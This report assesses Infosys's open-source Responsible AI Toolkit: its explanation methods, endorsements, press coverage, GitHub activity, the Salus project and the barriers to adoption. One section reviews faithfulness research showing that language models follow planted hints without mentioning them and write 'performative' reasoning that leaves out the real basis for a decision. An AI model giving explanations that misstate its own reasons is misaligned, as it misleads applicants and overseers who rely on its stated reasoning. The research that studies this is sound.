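Infosys has tried to replace GPT-4o with smaller models that customers could run themselves, which would also keep their text and pictures away from an outside provider. It fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft language model, to judge text. Each check took more than 10 seconds on a GPU and more than 30 on an ordinary processor. Infosys found that this cost more than paying for API calls, and put the work on hold. For images, it tried a compressed version of a vision model from Alibaba's Qwen family, but it was too inaccurate.

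Infosys deserves credit for reporting failures, but it does not say how many texts or images it used, how accurate either model was, or how GPT-4o did on the same material. "Too inaccurate" could mean 60% or 90% accuracy. The timings are hard to use without knowing the type of GPU and the length of the texts.

The cost comparison also depends on volume. A GPU that checks one text at a time, taking 10 seconds for each, can check 360 an hour. If the GPU costs $1 an hour to rent, a bank that keeps it fully busy pays about 0.3 cents a check, while a bank that sends it 36 texts an hour pays nearly 3 cents. Infosys may well have made the right decision for its own customers, but another company could not tell from these reports whether to do the same. Small models have also improved since the trials, so the results are weak evidence of what a small model could do now.

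### Explaining conventional models

A rejected loan applicant will probably care more about why the bank turned her down than about group averages. The toolkit offers three methods for explaining the decisions of conventional machine-learning models, such as one that scores loan applications: SHAP, LIME and anchors.

SHAP divides a prediction among the features that went into it. It uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1951 to divide a team's winnings among its players. Suppose a model gives an average applicant a 40% chance of approval. For one applicant, knowing only her income raises the figure to 70%, knowing only her credit history raises it to 50%, and knowing both raises it to 90%. Income adds 30 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 35. Credit history adds 10 or 20, so its value is 15. The two values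 add up to the full 50-point increase. The number of possible orders grows so quickly with the number of features that the software usually has to approximate.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the model, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula might show that an extra ₹10,000 of monthly income adds four points for this applicant, but it holds only for applications similar to hers.

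Anchors produce a rule instead of a set of weights, such as "if income is above ₹80,000 and there are no missed payments, the model approves at least 95% of the time, whatever else changes." The rule is easy to understand, but it may cover only a few applicants.

Kaye and Dixon call SHAP and LIME "popular but faulty". They argue that both replace a complex model with a simpler, linear one, which can mislead. SHAP's results depend on which features someone chooses to include in the calculation. In one survey they cite, many data scientists who used SHAP tools could not accurately say what the values meant, and some trusted the tools anyway because they were popular. LIME samples at random, so running it twice on the same case can give different explanations. Fixing the random seed makes the explanation repeatable but no more accurate. A company can also manipulate explanations, for example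 to hide the influence of a feature it should not have used.

These are mostly arguments against careless use. SHAP and LIME are useful for debugging, where a developer can test their explanations. It is riskier to give those explanations as the official reason for refusing a loan. For high-stakes decisions, Kaye and Dixon cite research that recommends using a model simple enough to understand directly, where possible, rather than explaining a complex one afterwards.

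Infosys' *Explaining the Unexplainable in AI* (2025), a paper for financial companies, is more enthusiastic. It describes Shapley methods as among the most mathematically robust and says LIME can be "invaluable" in regulated settings. It also says that no method is sufficient alone and recommends combining several to get a "consensus view". Combining methods is useful because a disagreement between SHAP and LIME is a reason to investigate. But both work by feeding altered inputs to the same model, so they can share an error, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

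### How the criticism landed

Kaye and Dixon reported that more than 38% of the governance tools they reviewed mentioned, recommended or included the four-fifths rule, SHAP or LIME. Andrews, in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, puts the number reviewed at 18, so the figure amounts to seven tools. It includes passing mentions. For example, Andrews says a 2021 paper by NITI Aayog, an Indian government think tank, referred to SHAP and LIME only briefly. The percentage shows that the methods were common in official guidance, but it is weak evidence of how much harm they did.

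The review came out more than a year before the toolkit, so it did not assess Infosys's software. It criticised the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, in which Andrews counts 15 entries that used or referred to one of the three methods. Karine Perset, who led the OECD's work on AI governance, told Andrews that she agreed with the concerns, but that the OECD could not vet every tool and did not endorse the ones it listed. The OECD was working on a way for people to report problems. The toolkit is also in the catalogue, but by Perset's account a listing is not evidence of quality.

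Later work has mostly supported the broader complaint. In Tech Policy Press' *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, a speaker involved in NIST's framework for AI risk said that many questions about how to measure such risks are "still unsolved research". Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, reviewed 226 tools and found that only 36.3% came with any evidence that their makers had checked whether they were usable or effective. Even a hypothetical case study counted as evidence.

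### Written reasoning as an explanation

SHAP and LIME suit models with a fixed list of inputs. For language models, the toolkit mainly prompts the model to write out its reasoning. In chain of thought, the model works through a problem step by step before answering. In thread of thought, which is for long or messy material, the model summarises and analyses each section in turn. In graph of thought, the model produces several partial ideas, which the software can score, combine or send back for improvement.

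These methods can improve answers, but they don't necessarily explain them. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes two ways an explanation can be unfaithful: it can include reasons that played no part in the answer, or leave out something that did.

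A common test is to plant a hint in the prompt, such as a loan officer's note that reads "I'd say no to this one." Suppose the model refuses the loan, and its written reasoning mentions only the applicant's debts. If it approves the same application without the note, the note changed the decision and the explanation left it out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews several studies, including one from 2025, in which models often followed hints without mentioning them. It also cites 2026 work on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

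Other tests interfere with the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning or replaced it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three requirements for faithful reasoning: it must be enough to determine the answer, contain everything relevant from the prompt, and affect the answer. A neat explanation can be enough to determine the answer without having affected it, because the model may have produced the answer directly from the prompt.

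*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two more favourable studies from 2025, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. The steps of a long calculation are therefore more trustworthy than a justification for an answer the model could give without reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a finding that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and structure of the reasoning, so good results on mathematical problems would not show that explanations of loan decisions are faithful. Infosys's research on these methods, in *BELL*, used mathematical problems.

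Infosys concedes part of this in its paper for financial companies, which says that asking a model for its steps "does not always reveal a perfect internal map" but offers clues and exposes inconsistencies. That is fair for a developer looking for faults, but it understates the problem for a refused applicant, because the steps may leave out the actual reason for the refusal. Thread of thought and graph of thought don't obviously help, since they produce more text of the same kind.

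A bank can at least test individual explanations. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a method that changes the factors a model's explanation gave as decisive and checks whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. If the explanation cites the applicant's debts, the bank can halve the debts in the prompt and run the model again. If the application is still rejected, the bank shouldn't send her a letter that gives her debts as the reason.

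## Who uses the toolkit and how people responded

Infosys published endorsements of the toolkit from three people: Abhishek Singh, an additional secretary at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology; Sunil Abraham, a public policy director at Meta; and Joshua Bamford, head of science, technology and innovation at the British High Commission. All three welcomed the release of the code, but none reported a test result or described using the software.

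In his statement on Infosys's product page, Singh predicted that the release would make tools for security, privacy and fairness more widely available, and said he was "sure" that start-ups and developers would benefit. According to Infosys's *Starter Pack for Responsible Innovation* (2026), a guide for developers in India and Britain, his ministry issued an advisory in 2024 on testing and labelling AI systems. Free testing software makes that kind of advice easier to follow, so the ministry had its own reason to welcome the release.

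Abraham congratulated Infosys on making the toolkit openly available, then talked about open code and open datasets in general. At the time, Meta was giving away its Llama models and arguing for openness in AI, so code releases by other large companies supported its argument.

Bamford praised the toolkit most strongly, calling it "a benchmark for technological excellence", though he gave no measurements. In his foreword to the *Starter Pack*, he describes a partnership between the High Commission and Infosys under a British-Indian programme for 2025–26. The partnership may have begun after he endorsed the toolkit. The pack recommends the toolkit to developers alongside IBM's AI Fairness 360, TensorFlow Privacy and Microsoft's Presidio, but Infosys staff wrote it.

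Infosys doesn't say whether any of the endorsers' organisations took part in the beta test.

### Press coverage

The press mostly repeated the company's announcement. AIwire's *Infosys Launches Open-Source Responsible AI Toolkit* (2025) reprinted it, and Scientific Computing World's *Infosys launches open-source Responsible AI Toolkit* used almost the same wording. Mitchell's *Infosys launches open-source Responsible AI Toolkit* (2025) paraphrased it for a British trade publication. The Indian broadcaster NDTV ran a syndicated story, *Infosys Unveils Open Source 'Responsible AI' Toolkit To Promote Ethical Use*, and noted that its staff had edited only the headline.

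The syndicated story made the toolkit sound slightly better than the press release had. It changed Infosys's promise to "detect and mitigate" risks to "detect and prevent". It also said the toolkit is easy to implement because it is open source, but permission to change code doesn't make the code easy to install, and the toolkit takes some work to set up.

All four articles come from one company's text, though a reader could mistake them for four separate opinions. No journalist or researcher seems to have published a review based on running the toolkit.

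### Activity on GitHub

On GitHub, a star is a bookmark, a fork is a copy of a project under another user's account, and an issue is usually a bug report or a request. The table combines one snapshot each from Ecosyste.ms (a service that collects data about open-source projects), Good First Issue's *Infosys/Infosys-Responsible-AI-Toolkit*, and SourcePulse.

| Date | Stars | Forks | Other activity |
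|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, probably spring 2025 | 49 | 23 | Code updated five days earlier |
| December 2025 | 263 | 54 | 33 open issues; code updated on 3 December |
| May 2026 | 274 | Not given | 4 new stars, 1 proposed code change and no new issues in 30 days; last commit about two months earlier |

The toolkit gained about 27 stars a month up to mid-December 2025 and about 2 a month over the next five months. This is a steep drop, though interest in open-source projects often fades after launch. SourcePulse rates the project's responsiveness as "Inactive" and places it in the "top 94.6%" of the projects it follows. Read literally, that means nearly all of them rank higher.

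Two months without a commit matters more for guardrails than for finished software such as a date converter, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks and a check that relies on known examples gradually becomes less effective.

The 33 open issues are hard to interpret because Good First Issue gives only the number, and GitHub's total usually includes proposed code changes as well as bug reports. The issues could be complaints from users or the developers' own to-do list. The snapshots also don't show how many contributors work outside Infosys. That number would be a better measure of whether a community has formed than the 274 stars, which could easily have all come from Infosys's more than 300,000 employees.

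### Comparison with other projects

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues counted 1,600 stars and 514 forks for IBM's AI Fairness 360 in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022). Fairlearn, which Microsoft started and volunteers now maintain, had 1,200 stars and 280 forks.

Those projects were older than Infosys's toolkit is now. IBM released AI Fairness 360 in September 2018, and it averaged about 40 stars a month through early 2022, compared with about 18 a month for the Infosys toolkit in its first 15 months. The gap is probably wider than it looks, because far more developers were working on AI in 2025 than in 2020. But fairness is only one part of the Infosys toolkit. Its moderation layer competes with guardrail libraries such as NeMo Guardrails, which AI Alliance's *The state of open source trust* describes as an open-source toolkit for adding programmable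 guardrails.

AI Fairness 360 also had 1,220 members in its Slack channel, mostly engineers asking for help with errors. These requests are better evidence of use than stars, because people rarely ask for help with software they aren't running. Infosys offers an email address and a page for contributions, so any similar questions about its toolkit may be in private emails.

The Linux Foundation's *AI Trust & Ethics Toolkits*, a collection updated on 14 March 2025, lists 4,657 contributors from 606 organisations for SHAP, an explanation method included in the Infosys toolkit. It lists 696 contributors from 72 organisations for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which tests models against attacks. These totals presumably include people who report problems as well as those who write code. They also have gaps, since the collection lists no contributors for Giskard, another testing tool. The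 Infosys toolkit isn't in the collection, but it was only 16 days old at the time of the update.

### What stars miss

GitHub stars and forks are a poor measure of private use. A bank could download the toolkit once and run it on every customer message without leaving a trace on GitHub. The MIT License doesn't require the bank to tell anyone, and it may prefer not to, because naming its guardrails would help people who want to get around them.

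In the early snapshot, the toolkit had about half as many forks (copies) as stars (bookmarks), while an Infosys framework for testing websites had more forks than stars, 176 to 119.

Infosys's own client work would also be hard to see. In its report under the G7 Hiroshima process, Infosys says it shares the results of client risk evaluations according to the contracts. The public would probably never hear whether the toolkit stopped a client's chatbot from leaking passport numbers or failed to do so.

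The figures show that few people are publicly building on the project. There could still be substantial private use, but the figures aren't evidence of it.

### Salus

Institutions have dealt with the toolkit in several ways, some of which are better evidence of use than others. An organisation can list software without trying it, and a company can contribute code that nobody runs. Integrating the toolkit, so that another program calls it, takes more commitment. A named organisation's account of what it uses the toolkit for and how well it works would be stronger evidence still.

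The largest contribution came on 31 March 2025, when Infosys gave the toolkit's code to Salus, a new project at LF Networking, the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts open-source networking software. LF Networking (2025) announced Salus alongside Essedum, a framework for building AI applications for networks, which also started from Infosys code. Infosys is a premier member of LF Networking and has a seat on its board. TelecomTV's *LFN teams with Infosys on two new AI projects* reported the launch from an industry summit in London and quoted the announcement to describe what Salus does.

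Salus has received much less attention than Essedum since then. LF Networking's *2025 Year In Review* (2026) has updates on ten projects, including Essedum but not Salus, which it mentions mainly in passing as a source of guardrails against bias and privacy problems. The best public evidence of integration is the Essedum update, which says that the toolkit from Salus adds guardrails to Essedum and that release 2 brings "tighter Salus integration". The update describes release 2 as already "in place" but doesn't say which of the toolkit's checks Essedum runs. Infosys supplied the initial code for both projects, so a link between them is little evidence of demand from anyone else.

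The review is more specific about other projects. It says that Walmart's retail and e-commerce systems use L3AF, a tool for managing small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. It also says that eight contributors at four companies made more than 100 code changes to CNTi, which tests telecoms software. It gives no such figures for Salus and names no telecoms company that uses it.

In late 2026, LF Networking's home page showed the logos of four projects, including Essedum but not Salus. The omission is only weak evidence that Salus has stalled, because ONAP, one of the group's best-established projects, was missing too.

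### The IBM case study

IBM's *AI at scale* comes closest to documenting use of the toolkit. It describes how Infosys used IBM's watsonx.governance to build a system for approving and tracking its AI projects. Each project goes through a risk assessment and a review board, and the software fills in parts of the compliance questionnaires. IBM reports that the system governs more than 2,700 AI use cases, has had no downtime and has improved operational efficiency by 150%.

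IBM lists the toolkit as one of the system's four components but doesn't say what it does there, and credits the results to the system as a whole. Much of the work IBM describes is administrative, such as sorting projects by risk and sending them for approval, which the toolkit's guardrails don't do. The 2,700 use cases are therefore not a count of toolkit installations. Some may use its privacy or toxicity checks, and others may not use it at all.

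The efficiency figure is also vague, because IBM gives no baseline and doesn't define efficiency. A 150% improvement could mean, for example, that reviewers went from handling 10 projects a week to 25. IBM and Infosys sell this kind of system together, so both gain from a good result. At most, the case study suggests that Infosys uses the toolkit somewhere in its own operations, not that an outside customer does.

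### Catalogues and questionnaires

The toolkit's entry in the OECD catalogue had no use cases in January 2026, although the page invites users to submit them. This is only weak evidence of low use, because few companies have a reason to submit one. The listing is equally weak evidence in the toolkit's favour, since the OECD doesn't vet or endorse its entries. *RAI Guidelines* (2023) found that the OECD's website listed 613 toolkits for responsible AI, well before Infosys released this one.

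In the Hiroshima report, published on 8 January 2026, almost a year after the toolkit's release, Infosys still counted the toolkit among its contributions to AI safety. It also cited the toolkit as a way to build fairness and privacy into projects that support the UN's development goals. Infosys wrote the report's answers itself and gave no figures for users, installations or harms prevented.

### Why people may not use a free tool

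Deng and colleagues watched practitioners try AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn for the first time. The participants built a model to decide which students needed tutoring, using data on about 650 pupils at Portuguese secondary schools. They then explored the two toolkits while thinking aloud. Eleven people finished, and another 56 answered at least part of a survey.

Ten of the eleven said that a toolkit had to fit easily into their existing work before their company would adopt it. Eight noticed that Fairlearn resembled scikit-learn, a machine-learning library they already used. Infosys's toolkit takes more work to add, because a developer has to install separate services and write code that sends requests to them. A familiar library might need only a few extra lines in an existing program.

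Time was another obstacle. Of the 24 people who answered a survey question about it, 14 said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. A developer in a hurry can install Presidio directly to hide personal data, or SHAP to explain a loan model. The Infosys toolkit packages both, but this saves time only for someone who needs several checks at once.

Employers also have to want the checks. Of 24 respondents, 22 said that demand from stakeholders, such as managers or customers, affected whether they tested for fairness. Only 5 of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for dealing with fairness. A free tool removes the licence cost, but that may never have been the main obstacle.

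People who adopt a toolkit don't always use it well. Nine participants assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute, and seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such attributes. None of those seven considered whether the remaining data might reveal the same information indirectly. Participants often copied code straight from the toolkits' examples. Of the seven participants who set out to predict a number, such as a grade, five switched to predicting a category because the toolkits supported that better. A bank could similarly test the loan decision that the software handles most easily and overlook the one that causes the most harm.

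The study is small and predates ChatGPT. The researchers recruited interviewees partly through personal contacts, and the one-hour session may have encouraged people to rush, although participants said they worked the same way in their jobs. The study also covered only fairness. Privacy checks may be easier to win support for within a company, because a leaked identity number is easier to recognise than an unfair model.

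Later work supports this. *Farsight* (2024), which presents a tool for spotting possible harms when designing AI applications, cites earlier research that attributes slow adoption to practitioners' lack of knowledge, too little contact with the people affected, and company culture. Kuehnert and colleagues sort tools by the user's role and the stage of the project. For people deploying AI, for example, they list different tools for setting strategy, auditing data and testing models. Infosys aims one toolkit at large companies, start-ups, universities and policymakers, which have quite different needs. The toolkit's visual interface may help users explain results to managers, since Deng and colleagues found that charts and dashboards made this easier.

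### The case for releasing it anyway

People can benefit from open code without installing it. In the survey by Deng and colleagues, 32 of 39 respondents said they would explore a fairness toolkit to learn about the concepts. Some interviewees wanted to read the code so they could build their own tools. A count of the Infosys toolkit's users would leave out, for example, a student who learns from its code how a jailbreak check works, or a bank that copies one function into its own software.

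Outsiders can also inspect the code for faults. The passport-number problem and the documentation about elevators are embarrassing, but people can find them because Infosys published its code and documentation. A closed guardrail product may have similar faults that its buyers cannot see.

A hospital can run the privacy module on its own machines and search patients' letters for names without sending the letters to an outside company, provided it avoids the checks that depend on a cloud service. It can also fix faults without waiting for Infosys, and keep using the code if Infosys stops maintaining it. That last benefit matters more now that updates have slowed, though the hospital would need a programmer who understands the code.
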